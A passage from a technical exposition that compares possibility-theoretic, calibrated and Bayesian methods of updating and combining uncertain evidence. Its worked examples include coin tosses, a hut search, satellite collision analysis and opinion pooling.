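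This argument is modeled on Arnold Zellner's 1988 derivation of Bayes' rule for probabilities, which compares input and output information using a single average. By that measure, no rule can create information, and even an agent who becomes nearly certain without good evidence is counted as having lost some. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif attribute this to the averaging, and consider the state-by-state comparison an advantage of possibility theory.

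Their other derivation adapts axioms that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published for probabilities in 2016. It represents evidence by a loss, a number for each state that is higher the worse the state fits the data. The negative logarithm of the likelihood is one example. The axioms are:

1. Updating on one loss and then on another gives the same result as updating once on their sum.
2. Ruling out some states before an update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards.
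3. Raising the loss on a set of states does not raise the possibility of the set.
4. A loss that is the same for every state changes nothing.
5. Adding a constant to every state's loss does not affect the result.

If there are at least three states, it follows that the agent must multiply each prior grade by exp(−w × loss), for some constant w, and divide by the largest product. Axiom 2 makes the ratio between two states' grades independent of all the other states. Axiom 1 makes the effects of successive losses accumulate, and an exponential turns a sum of losses into a product of the factors that multiply the grade. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss and w = 1, this is the rule for the coin.

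Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif state axiom 3 as a strict decrease. Their own rule violates this, because a state with a much higher grade than every other state keeps grade 1 when its loss increases slightly. The weaker form above also permits w = 0, in which case the agent ignores all evidence.

The two derivations are less independent than they look, because both assume that independent evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale (the third assumption about S in one, axiom 1 in the other). Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif acknowledge this, and accept that a different way of combining evidence, such as the minimum, would lead to a different rule. Someone who prefers the minimum can therefore reject both derivations by rejecting this assumption. For those who accept multiplication, the derivations show that it is not specific to probability.

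### Why the data cannot reveal the strength of evidence

Neither derivation fixes w, which measures how strongly the evidence counts. With w = 2, the agent treats the ten tosses as if they were twenty with the same proportion of heads, and the grades become 0.00002, 0.339 and 1. With w = 1/2, they become 0.063, 0.763 and 1. All of these are legitimate possibility distributions, because raising the grades to a positive power keeps them between 0 and 1 and the top grade at 1.

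An agent might hope to learn w by choosing the value that makes the prior and the data most consistent, which means the value with the largest M. Suppose that the prior grades of the three biases are 0.5, 1 and 0.4:

| Strength w | Consistency M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.763 |
| 1 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.4 |

Consistency is greatest at w = 0 for any prior and any data, because evidence that the agent ignores cannot conflict with anything. A relative likelihood is at most 1, so a higher power can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and M never rises with w. With a flat prior, M is 1 at every strength and gives no guidance. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif conclude that "one cannot learn how well one knows something".

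If the tosses are independent and the three biases are real chances, the probability model still sets the strength at 1. The strength is arbitrary when the evidence is an expert's grades or a loss chosen for convenience, and Bayesians who update on losses face the same problem. The problem also arises when the agent does not know how much several sources overlap. The searcher who suspects that the same sheep caused two warm readings might count them at less than full strength, but the grades do not determine how much less. With a detailed model of how the errors occur, the agent could estimate the overlap from many readings as an ordinary parameter. Without such a model, Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif recommend choosing w by how often the resulting conclusions turn out right.

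### Large samples

For a bias that can take any value between 0 and 1, Houssineau, Chada and Delande (2019), in *Elements of Asymptotic Theory with Outer Probability Measures*, give a counterpart of the Beta distribution. After r heads and t tails, with p = r/(r + t), the grade of θ is

(θ/p)^r × ((1 − θ)/(1 − p))^t.

The parameters are the numbers of heads and tails, and both are zero in the state of ignorance, so the agent does not have to choose among Laplace's, Jeffreys's and Jaynes's priors. This starting point is also the same whether the plan is to toss the coin ten times or to stop at the seventh head, whereas a reference prior depends on the plan.

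In classical statistics, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes what happens to a Bayesian posterior as data accumulate. It approaches a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the data and not on the prior. Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory*, prove a version for possibilities. It concerns independent observations from a distribution with an unknown parameter, and Hieu and colleagues set three conditions:

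1. The set of parameter values is compact and convex, which for a single parameter means a closed interval of finite length.
2. The true value belongs to the set, and the value with the highest likelihood converges to it.
3. The prior grades are continuous and positive near the true value.

For large samples, the grade of θ is then approximately exp(−J(θ − c)²/2). The centre c approaches the value with the highest likelihood. J, the observed information, measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. For n coin tosses with a proportion p of heads, J is n/(p(1 − p)).

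The approximation is tolerable even for small samples. After seven heads in ten tosses, a bias 0.2 below the peak has an exact grade of 0.439, and the formula gives 0.386. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a bias 0.02 below the peak has an exact grade of 0.395, and the formula again gives 0.386. The theorem does not give the size of the error for a given number of observations. It also does not cover the three-bias coin, because three separate points are not a convex set.

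The ordinary Bayesian curve has the same centre and the same J, so with a lot of data the possibilistic agent narrows down the parameter at the same rate as the Bayesian, and the information in both priors fades. But Houssineau and colleagues emphasise that the difference between starting with a probability distribution and starting with a possibility distribution never disappears. An interval that has probability 0.95 for the Bayesian has a necessity of only about 0.85. The proposition that the parameter lies above the peak has probability 1/2 for the Bayesian, but possibility 1 and necessity 0 for the possibilistic agent, however many observations they make.

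### Updating every prior

An agent can also represent ignorance with the set of all prior probability distributions, conditioning each one by Bayes' rule when evidence comes in. For the three-bias coin, the predicted probability of heads ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 both before any tosses and after seven heads in ten. The range stays the same because the set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to a bias of 0.2 and another that assigns probability 1 to a bias of 0.8, and conditioning cannot change either.

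Philosophers call this belief inertia, and excluding the dogmatic priors does not remove it. Suppose the set contains every Beta prior, none of which is dogmatic. After 1,000 heads in a row, Beta(1, 1,000,000) still gives the next head a probability of only 0.001, and other priors in the set give lower values. With enough data, the prediction from any one prior would approach the observed frequency, but after any given amount of data, the predictions from some priors have barely changed.

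The usual remedy is to limit how much weight the priors carry against the data. If the set contains only Beta priors with a + b = 1, the predicted probability of heads after seven heads in ten ranges from 7/11 to 8/11, or 0.636 to 0.727. The lower end is the belief in heads that Smets's model gives for repeated trials. But the agent has to choose the limit, which determines how fast the range narrows.

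Choosing models that are close to the truth does not guarantee learning either. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove that Bayesian models can be as close as desired to the distribution that generates the data, by standard measures of distance, and still make the largest possible prediction error after any number of finite-precision observations.

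The likelihood-based rule avoids inertia because it grades each prior in the set by how probable it made the data. An agent who conditions each prior separately updates its predictions but never grades the priors themselves. The prior that was certain of 0.2 made the observed sequence 256 times less probable than the prior that was certain of 0.8, so its grade falls to 0.004. The flat prior gets 0.529. Houssineau (2026) points out in *What should we update?* that an agent can start with grade 1 for every probability distribution of an observation and still learn.

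The escape still depends on assumptions about how the observations are related. Suppose the states are all the probability distributions over entire sequences of tosses, whether or not the tosses are independent. One distribution gives probability 1 to the ten observed tosses followed by a head, and another gives probability 1 to the same ten followed by a tail. Both give the observed tosses probability 1, so both keep grade 1, and heads and tails remain fully possible on the eleventh toss, as they were on the first. The agent learns about the coin only by assuming that every toss has the same fixed bias.

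### The cost in coherence

Peter Walley's theory of upper and lower probabilities requires an agent's prices to avoid a sure loss and to be coherent. Prices are coherent when no combination of the agent's other commitments implies a better price than the one the agent quotes. Miranda summarises the theory in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*. Dubois and Prade note that possibility and necessity are coherent upper and lower probabilities when taken on their own. The difficulties start when the agent updates them or uses them to value payoffs.

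Coherence also links prices before and after an observation. If every prior in the set gives the data a positive probability, updated prices fit the earlier ones only if they come from conditioning every prior. This condition holds for an agent who starts with all priors over the three biases, since even a bias of 0.2 can produce seven heads in ten tosses, so coherence requires inertia. After the tosses, the likelihood-based agent would pay up to €0.418 for a ticket that pays €1 if the bias is 0.8, but someone who took every prior seriously beforehand could not have approved a plan to do so.

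Sometimes the result is a sure loss. Suppose a radio receiver names the walker's hut with probability 0.8 and each of the other two huts with probability 0.1, wherever the walker is. Before it names a hut, the searcher sells a ticket for €0.80 that pays €1 if the receiver is right, which is a fair price wherever the walker is. The receiver then names hut 1. The relative likelihoods are 1, 0.125 and 0.125, so hut 1 has necessity 0.875, and the searcher buys a €1 ticket on hut 1 for €0.875. The two tickets now pay the same, so the payouts cancel and the searcher has lost €0.075. Walley and Moral's rules avoid sure loss, but plain relative likelihoods do not if the agent also treats them as limits on prices. Houssineau's 2018 paper invites this use by suggesting that a possibility is the highest subjective probability one would give to an event.

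Valuing payoffs by the largest product causes a further inconsistency. For the three-bias coin, a ticket that pays €1 on tails has an upper value of €0.291, so adding a guaranteed €1 should raise this to €1.291. The package pays €2 on tails and €1 on heads, which averages €1.50 if the coin is fair and €1.20 if the bias is 0.8. Multiplying by the grades gives 0.582 × €1.50 = €0.87 and 1 × €1.20 = €1.20, so the upper value is only €1.20. The agent would sell the package for €1.20, which leaves €0.20 for the original ticket, as if a bias of 0.8 were certain.

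Houssineau accepts that the updated measure is not coherent and proposes repairing it at the end of the calculation. The agent updates the grades as before, drops every state whose grade is at or below a threshold, and treats the remaining states equally. With a threshold of 0.1, the biases 0.5 and 0.8 remain, and heads has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, only 0.8 remains. The repaired prices are consistent with each other at any one time, but the agent has to choose the threshold, and the repair does not ensure that the prices are consistent with those from before the tosses.

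Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, shows that principles of coherence are compatible with the likelihood principle and with limits on how often procedures mislead. But an agent who starts by accepting every prior cannot then learn coherently.

### When evidence increases ignorance

Evidence can also make an agent more ignorant, which is called dilation when it widens a range of probabilities. Under the likelihood-based rule, this happens when new data conflict with the current grades. Suppose a coin's bias toward heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. One tail gives these biases grades of 1 and 0.25, so the ignorance gap is 0.25. If the next toss is a head, the products are 1 × 0.2 and 0.25 × 0.8, which are both 0.2. Dividing both by 0.2 gives grades of 1 and 1, so the agent is completely ignorant again. A Bayesian with a flat prior likewise returns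 to a probability of 1/2 for each bias.

Houssineau notes that there is no dilation when the agent starts with grade 1 for every state, since no grade can rise above 1. But this holds only for the first update. The agent in the example started from complete ignorance, and the second toss still raised a grade. This happened because the update divides by the largest product, which raises every grade when the best-supported state loses support. Without the division, no grade could rise, but the top grade would fall below 1, which leaves open the possibility that the true state is not on the list.

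In the best-known cases of dilation, the range widens whatever the agent learns. Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight and the searcher knows nothing about whether the walker is in hut 1. Someone who knows both facts says that "the coin landed heads" and "the walker is in hut 1" are either both true or both false. The probability of heads was exactly 1/2, but now it equals the probability that the walker is in hut 1, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would have widened just as much if the searcher had been told that exactly one statement was true.

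Houssineau's rule gives the same result here, even though the searcher starts with a flat possibility distribution over where the walker is. The informant's statement has probability 1/2 whether or not the walker is in hut 1, so both grades stay at 1. But the coin must show heads if the walker is there and tails if not, so each side now has an upper probability of 1.

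## Possibilities calibrated against error rates

Relative likelihoods made the searcher too confident in the radio receiver. It indicates the right hut with probability 0.8, yet each time it indicated a hut, that hut's necessity rose to 0.875. Martin's possibilistic inferential model adds a step that corrects such errors. Martin holds that a method for drawing beliefs from data should seldom give strong support to a false proposition, whichever state is true, and argues that possibility distributions can guarantee this but probability distributions cannot.

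### How the calibration works

The agent has no prior information, only a model that gives the probability of any possible data under each parameter value θ. After observing data D, the agent grades θ in three steps:

1. Compute the relative likelihood of θ, R(D, θ), which is its likelihood as a fraction of the highest.
2. Collect all the possible data sets, including D itself, whose relative likelihood for θ is at most R(D, θ). These data sets fit θ no better than D does.
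3. Add up the probabilities that θ gives to these data sets. The total is the calibrated grade of θ.

The value that fits D best has a relative likelihood of 1, so step 2 collects every data set and the grade is 1. The grades therefore form a possibility distribution, and the maximum rule gives the possibility and necessity of any proposition. Each grade is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test.

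Suppose the receiver names hut 1. If the walker is in hut 2, the receiver can make two possible mistakes, each with a relative likelihood of 0.125, and their total probability is 0.2. The calibrated grade of hut 2 is therefore 0.2, as is the grade of hut 3. The necessity of hut 1 is now 0.8, which matches the receiver's accuracy, and the pair of trades that cost the searcher €0.075 breaks even.

If a coin lands heads in all five tosses, the hypothesis that it is fair has a relative likelihood of (1/2)⁵, or 0.031. Only all heads and all tails fit a fair coin this badly. With four heads and one tail, the relative likelihood would be 0.38. A fair coin produces all heads or all tails with probability 2/32, so the calibrated possibility that the coin is fair is 0.0625. The proposition that the coin favours heads then has necessity 0.9375. Uncalibrated relative likelihoods would give it necessity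 0.969, and a Bayesian with a flat prior would give it probability 0.984.

Calibration can make the agent more or less cautious, depending on the number of parameters. For large samples, Martin approximates the grade of θ by the probability that a chi-squared variable exceeds −2 log R(D, θ), with as many degrees of freedom as the model has parameters. A relative likelihood of 0.147 becomes 0.05 with one parameter, stays at 0.147 with two, and becomes 0.954 with ten. Raw relative likelihoods can therefore rule out far too much when a model has many parameters. For a single parameter, an interval to which a Bayesian assigns probability 0.95 has a calibrated necessity of 0.95, where relative likelihoods gave only 0.85.

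### The guarantee

Martin calls the central property validity. For any α between 0 and 1, the probability that the true value θ receives a grade of α or lower is at most α.

The proof is short when there are finitely many possible data sets. Among those that would give θ a grade of α or less, let D* be the one with the highest relative likelihood for θ. None of these data sets fits θ better than D* does, so the agent includes them all in step 2 when grading θ on D*. Their total probability is therefore at most the grade that D* gives θ, which is at most α. If no data set gives θ such a low grade, the probability is zero.

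The maximum rule extends the guarantee from single values to propositions. If A is false, the true value lies outside A, so "not A" is at least as possible as the true value. A can then have a necessity of 1 − α or more only if the true value has a grade of α or less, which happens with probability at most α. This bound holds even if someone chooses A after seeing the data.

If a fair coin lands on the same side in all of five tosses, the false proposition that it is biased has necessity 0.9375. The probability of such a run is 0.0625, exactly the limit that validity sets for a necessity that high. Raw relative likelihoods give the proposition a necessity of 0.969 after the same run, which occurs twice as often as validity allows for that value.

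An agent who graded every value 1 would also satisfy validity, but would learn nothing. Martin answers this worry with a theorem, proved with Jonathan Williams, which shows that in large samples the calibrated grades narrow down the parameter as efficiently as a Bayesian posterior. *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models* (Martin and Patel, 2026) adds that only low possibilities are informative. A high possibility tells us little about a hypothesis, because its rivals may be just as plausible.

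### Satellites on a collision course

The main evidence that probabilities lack this guarantee comes from Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. When two satellites are about to pass each other, operators estimate their positions from noisy tracking data and compute the probability of a collision. Let r be the combined radius of the satellites and S the standard deviation of the error in their estimated separation, in each of two directions. With a flat prior, the computed probability is highest when the estimate is a direct hit, and then it equals

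1 − exp(−r² / (2S²)).

If S is ten times r, this maximum is 0.005. The operator will therefore be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Beyond a certain point, noisier data raise this confidence further, which aerospace engineers call probability dilution. Balch and colleagues write that ratios of S to r above ten are typical, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

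Lowering the alarm threshold helps less as the error grows. A NASA team treats a computed probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this rule catches 91% of head-on collisions when the error S is ten times the combined radius r, and 65% when it is twenty times r. Above 33.74 times r the rule catches none, because the computed probability is below the threshold even when the data indicate a direct hit. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is an error of about 170 metres.

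The false confidence theorem generalises the example to any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over a continuous parameter. For any degree of belief and any frequency, both below 1, some false proposition will receive at least that belief at least that often. Balch and colleagues prove this by taking an interval around the true value so small that it can hold very little probability. The proposition that the true value lies outside the interval is false, but it gets nearly all the probability. For instance, if a measurement has a normal error with standard deviation 1 and the prior is flat, an interval of length 0.1 never gets a probability above 0.04, so the false proposition always gets at least 0.96.

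Nobody would normally ask about such an interval, and *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) acknowledges that the theorem proves only that affected propositions exist. Martin conjectures that they tend to concern non-linear functions of the parameters, such as the distance between two satellites or the point where a regression line crosses zero. Martin simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 observations each from a line that crosses zero at −3. The Bayesian posterior often gave high probability to the false claim that the crossing point is greater than −1.

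Balch and colleagues recommend moving a satellite whenever the uncertainty regions around the estimated positions overlap, which caps the rate of missed collisions at a level the operator chooses. With a combined radius of 5 metres, an error of 50 metres and a 5% cap, the satellite would move whenever the estimated miss distance is below about 127 metres. If collisions are rare, nearly all of these manoeuvres would be unnecessary, and the cap on missed collisions does not limit the number of unnecessary manoeuvres.

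### Replies on behalf of probability

*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) accepts the criticism of the Bayesian calculation but not the conclusion that probability is at fault. It constructs a confidence distribution, which is a probability distribution with correct error rates, directly for the distance between the satellites. In one case, the true distance is 1.99, the combined radius is 2, the error is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. The Bayesian 90% interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes a collision, while the confidence distribution gives an interval from 0 to 8.63 and assigns 0.222 to a collision. In simulations of 100,000 data sets at each noise level, the confidence distribution assigned more than 0.95 to safety in only 5% of cases, however noisy the data.

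So a probability distribution can avoid false confidence about whether the satellites will collide. Cunen and colleagues claim this only for statements that the distance lies in some interval. The theorem's construction shows that their method can still give false confidence in the claim that the distance lies outside a tiny interval. They also cannot derive their distribution from the joint distribution of the two coordinates, so each new question may need its own analysis. The calibrated possibility distribution avoids false confidence for all propositions at once.

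Bayesians can also defend the original 99.5%. Suppose the true separations in past encounters were spread evenly over an area much wider than the tracking error. The flat prior is then correct, and about 0.5% of the encounters with a computed collision probability of 0.5% end in collision. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) concedes that false confidence disappears when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. The Bayesian asks how often a report of 99.5% is right across all encounters, while Balch and colleagues ask how often it misleads in the encounters that will end in collision. An operator who knows the base rate can weigh a 0.5% risk of losing a satellite against the cost of fuel, without treating 99.5% as safe.

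Validity limits how often a false proposition gains strong support, but when the base rate of true propositions is low, most strongly supported propositions can still be false. If 999 fair coins and one two-headed coin are each tossed five times, about 62 of the fair coins will land the same way every time, and so will the two-headed one. For each of these 63 coins, the proposition that it is not fair has necessity 0.9375, but it is true of only one.

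In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) recommend calibration to the many researchers who choose a prior for convenience. A Bayesian's error rates are right on average if the prior matches the process that generated the parameters, but can be wrong otherwise. Calibration aims for error rates that hold for each parameter value separately, and these also hold on average under every prior.

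Evans, in *Review of Martin, Ryan (2019) False confidence, non-additive beliefs*, objects that the argument confuses evidence with belief. For Evans, data are evidence for a proposition if they raise its probability, whatever level it reaches. Suppose the prior is flat over a circle with a radius of 5 km, so that a collision with a combined radius of 5 metres has probability one in a million. If the data then point to a direct hit, with an error of 50 metres, the probability rises to about one in 200. On Evans's account, the data are evidence for a collision, even though safety is still far more probable. Evans also measures how often a Bayesian analysis would find evidence against a true value and notes that this rate falls to zero as data accumulate. This reply needs a genuine prior, which Martin assumes the agent lacks.

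### Induction and the sunrise

Martin and colleagues apply calibrated grades to the problem behind Laplace's rule of succession, where every trial so far has been a success. After ten successes in ten trials, the success rates with grades above 0.05 run from 0.733 to 1. To get a single prediction a, they first choose a measure of error, the square of the difference between a and the true rate. For each level between 0 and 1, they take the largest such error among the rates graded above that level, and then average over the levels. The prediction is the a with the smallest average. They report that it equals Laplace's after two successes, exceeds it for every other run, and generally lies below the prediction from Jeffreys's prior. Carrying out the minimisation for short runs gives these figures:

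| Successes in a row | Laplace | Calibrated possibility | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.879 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.939 | 0.955 |

Laplace put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to 1. The odds are 2.6 million to 1 with calibrated possibilities and 3.7 million to 1 with Jeffreys's prior.

Martin and colleagues count it as an advantage that the prediction stays below 1 without a prior. But the calculation uses squared error, and the number would change under a different loss. The agent therefore chooses a loss instead of a prior, and that choice is easier to defend when the prediction has a known practical use.

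They also argue that calibrated possibilities escape an objection to Bayesian induction that Karl Popper and David Miller published in 1983. Given evidence x, Popper and Miller split a hypothesis h into two parts. The first, "h or x", follows deductively from x. They took the second, "h or not x", to contain whatever in h goes beyond the evidence. They proved that x never raises the probability of the second part, and concluded that probabilistic support is purely deductive.

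The searcher's first warm reading over hut 1 illustrates the result. It raised the probability that the walker is in hut 1 from 0.333 to 0.571. But it lowered the probability of "the walker is in hut 1 or the reading will be cold" from 0.8 to 0.571, because the reading was warm and the statement can now be true only if the walker is in hut 1. Many philosophers deny that this disjunction isolates the inductive part of the hypothesis. If they are right, the fall is a weak reason to reject Bayesian learning.

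Martin and colleagues reply that under their method "h or not x" can have positive necessity after the evidence, provided every alternative to h has a grade below 1. They treat this as the rise that Popper and Miller found missing, but they define no value for the disjunction before the evidence arrives. A natural choice is its lowest probability across the states. If the walker is not in hut 1, the reading will be cold with probability 0.7, so this value is 0.7. After the warm reading, each other hut has a calibrated grade of 0.3, so the disjunction's necessity is again 0.7. When the hypothesis is that a coin favours heads and the evidence is five heads in five tosses, the value falls from 0.969 to 0.9375.

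It can never rise by this measure, because the calibrated grade of each rival includes the probability of the observed data under that rival. Calibrated possibilities are therefore no less vulnerable than probabilities to Popper and Miller's argument. They do handle Popper's other complaint differently, since two theories that both entail the evidence keep grade 1, and any earlier preference between them disappears.

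### More data, and stopping at will

An agent cannot update calibrated grades by multiplying them. After a single toss, the hypothesis that a coin is fair has grade 1 whatever the result, because heads and tails fit it equally well. Multiplying the grades from five tosses would leave it at 1 even after five heads, whereas calibrating the five tosses together gives 0.0625. Multiplication can also make a grade too low. If two independent experiments each produce a grade that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1 when θ is true, the product is 0.05 or lower about 20% of the time.

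The agent should instead keep the likelihood, which can be multiplied as new data arrive, and recalibrate from all the data. For a coin, this requires only the numbers of heads and tails and the plan for collecting them. Someone who remembers only yesterday's grades cannot recalibrate this way. Martin and colleagues describe updating an earlier possibility distribution as ongoing work.

The plan matters because step 2 depends on data that could have occurred but did not. Suppose the tosses are five heads followed by a tail. The relative likelihood of a fair coin is 0.233 under any plan. If the plan was to toss six times, zero, one, five or six heads would fit a fair coin no better than the observed result, so the grade is 14/64, or 0.219. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, only runs of five or more heads would fit no better, so the grade is 0.031. A Bayesian with a fixed prior draws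 the same conclusion in both cases.

The guarantee fails if the analyst calibrates for a fixed number of tosses but decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose the analyst checks a fair coin after five tosses, and again after ten if the first grade is above 0.0625. The chance of a grade of 0.0625 or less at one of the two checks is 7.2%. An analyst who keeps tossing and checking without limit is certain to reach a grade below 0.05 eventually, because the proportion of heads from a fair coin will at some point differ from one half by any given number of standard errors.

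*Regularized e-processes* (Martin, 2024) gives a version that remains valid however the analyst decides when to stop. For each θ, a hypothetical gambler starts with €1 and bets on the tosses at odds that are fair if θ is true. The gambler's wealth, e(θ), is an e-process. The anytime-valid grade of θ is 1/e(θ), or 1 if the gambler has not made a profit.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality: if θ is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose the gambler quits on first reaching €20. The game is fair, so the expected wealth is at most the initial €1, and the probability of reaching €20 is therefore at most 1/20. Likewise, the true value receives a grade of 0.05 or less with probability at most 0.05, whatever rule the analyst uses for stopping.

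The gambler can bet by following Laplace's rule. Each toss then multiplies the gambler's wealth by the result's probability under Laplace's rule, divided by its probability under θ. Against a fair coin, five heads multiply the wealth in turn by 1, 4/3, 3/2, 8/5 and 5/3, which brings it to €5.33 and gives a grade of 0.1875. The agent can therefore update after each toss by storing the wealth for each θ.

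| Tosses | Relative likelihood of a fair coin | Calibrated for a fixed number of tosses | Anytime-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 10 heads | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 5 heads, then a tail | 0.233 | 0.219 | 0.656 |

The anytime-valid grades no longer depend on the plan, but they are higher, so the analyst needs more data to rule out a fair coin. They also depend on a betting strategy, which here amounts to a flat prior. With a poor strategy, the analyst learns more slowly but the guarantee still holds, whereas a poor prior can mislead a Bayesian.

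Martin also shows how partial prior knowledge, such as being 95% sure that a quantity is positive, can lower the grades of the values it counts against. The guarantee then holds on average under every prior consistent with this knowledge, but no longer for each parameter value separately. If the quantity is negative, the analyst may rule out the true value at a rate above α.

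## Combining probability distributions by multiplication

Two searchers with separate drones may each have a probability distribution over the huts and share it by radio without sharing the readings behind it. Each searcher then needs a rule for combining the two distributions into one.

Product fusion multiplies the distributions state by state and rescales the result to sum to 1:

p(s) = p₁(s) × p₂(s) / K,

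where K is the sum of p₁(t) × p₂(t) over all states t.

Suppose a ranger has found hut 3 empty, leaving two states, and both searchers give hut 1 a probability of 0.6. The products are 0.36 for hut 1 and 0.16 for hut 2, so the fused probability of hut 1 is 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. Averaging gives 0.6. The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability of hut 1 divided by the probability of hut 2. Each searcher has odds of 1.5, and product fusion multiplies them to get 2.25.

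The average of two searchers' probabilities for a hut can never be higher than the larger of the two. That is right if both searchers reached 0.6 for hut 1 from the same reading, since the second report then adds nothing. If they used separate readings, there are two pieces of evidence for hut 1, and the combined probability should be higher than 0.6.

### When multiplying is correct

Product fusion follows from Bayes' rule under two assumptions:

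1. Both searchers started from a flat probability distribution. After evidence E₁, the first searcher's p₁(s) is therefore proportional to P(E₁ given s), and after E₂ the second searcher's p₂(s) is proportional to P(E₂ given s).
2. The evidence is conditionally independent. Once the state is fixed, E₁ makes E₂ neither more nor less probable, so P(E₁ and E₂ given s) is the product of the two likelihoods.

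Someone who started from a flat probability distribution and saw all the evidence would therefore have probabilities proportional to p₁(s) × p₂(s), which is the result of product fusion.

If two distributions share a prior that is not flat, their product counts the prior twice. Dividing the product by the prior before rescaling corrects this. For n sources with a common prior, the divisor is the prior raised to the power n − 1 (Dietrich and List 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*).

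The correction can be large. Suppose both searchers started at 0.6 for hut 1 because it is nearer the road, and neither has learned anything since. The corrected answer is 0.6, whereas plain product fusion gives 0.69. If both instead started at 0.3 and separate evidence raised each to 0.6, the corrected answer is 0.84. Both searchers report 0.6 in both cases, so a searcher who hears only "0.6" cannot tell which answer is right.

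The list of states matters for the same reason. Suppose all three huts are still possible and each searcher has had one warm reading over hut 1, using independent cameras. Each searcher now gives the huts probabilities of 4/7, 3/14 and 3/14. Product fusion gives hut 1 a probability of 0.78, the same as Bayes' rule gives after two warm readings. If the searchers report only "hut 1" and "not hut 1", with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7, product fusion gives hut 1 a probability of 0.64. Dividing the product by the prior over these two options, 1/3 and 2/3, before normalizing restores 0.78.

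Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* describes two forecasters who both give "no rain" a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/3 and light rain 1/6, and the other reverses these. Fusing their forecasts for the three outcomes raises "no rain" to 0.69, although neither forecaster thinks it more probable than not. If heavy and light rain are first combined into "rain", fusing the forecasts leaves "no rain" at 1/2.

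Averaging is correct when the probabilities describe alternative cases rather than separate pieces of evidence about one case. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, and the probability of yes is 0.3 on one and 0.8 on the other, the overall probability of yes is the average, 0.55.

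Tammet and colleagues measured the loss from choosing the wrong rule in bits per question. A loss of one bit halves a bettor's wealth relative to someone who bets with the correct probabilities. The loss was 0.089 bits for averaging reports that rest on independent evidence, and 0.085 bits for multiplying reports that describe alternative cases. After 100 questions, the bettor who averaged would have about 1/478 of the wealth of someone who used the correct probabilities. Counting correct yes-or-no answers would not reveal the difference between the rules, because both give a probability above 1/2 exactly when the two reported probabilities sum to more than 1.

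### From expert advice to disagreement between peers

Decision analysts arrived at the multiplication rule by asking how a decision maker should use an expert's probabilities. *Combining Expert Judgments* (Morris, 1977) proved that, if a single expert's probabilities are calibrated, the decision maker should multiply their own distribution by the expert's and rescale. It also obtained a similar rule for several experts. *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (Bordley, 1982) derived its formula from axioms about how a group should combine its experts' assessments.

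An early objection was that axioms cannot remove the need to think about dependence. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* argues that Morris's multiplicative rule gives the decision maker no way to express how much the expert's assessment overlaps with their own. Calibrating the expert properly requires modeling that overlap, which is the hard task the axioms were meant to avoid.

Logarithmic pooling is a wider family of rules. It raises each distribution to a power before multiplying:

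p(s) is proportional to p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ.

If every weight is 1, this is product fusion. If the weights sum to 1, it is a geometric average, and two reports of 0.6 give 0.6. Dietrich and List recommend the geometric average when everyone has the same information and differs only in how they interpret it, and product fusion when each person's information is private. If all n members of a group update on the same new evidence before pooling, the geometric average counts that evidence once, because the weights sum to 1, and product fusion counts it n times.

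Philosophers have proposed product fusion as a way to respond when a peer, someone whose judgement you respect, has a different degree of belief from yours. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call the rule "Upco" and defend it as an alternative to averaging. They use an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident of it. Averaging lowers the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague has confirmed the result. Product fusion raises it to 99.87%.

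The result of averaging also depends on the order in which people meet. If someone at 0.3 averages first with a peer at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8, the result is 0.6. Meeting them in the opposite order gives 0.525. Product fusion gives 0.63 in either order, because the order of the factors does not change a product.

Easwaran and colleagues regard Bayesian conditioning on the peer's report as the correct method, and offer product fusion as a shortcut. Full conditioning requires a probability for every report a peer might make in every state. They count over 300,000 combinations for two yes-or-no propositions and two peers who report in multiples of 0.1. The shortcut agrees with conditioning if the probability that a peer reports q is proportional to q when the proposition is true and to 1 − q when it is false. For example, such a peer is nine times as likely to report 0.9 when the proposition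 is true as when it is false.

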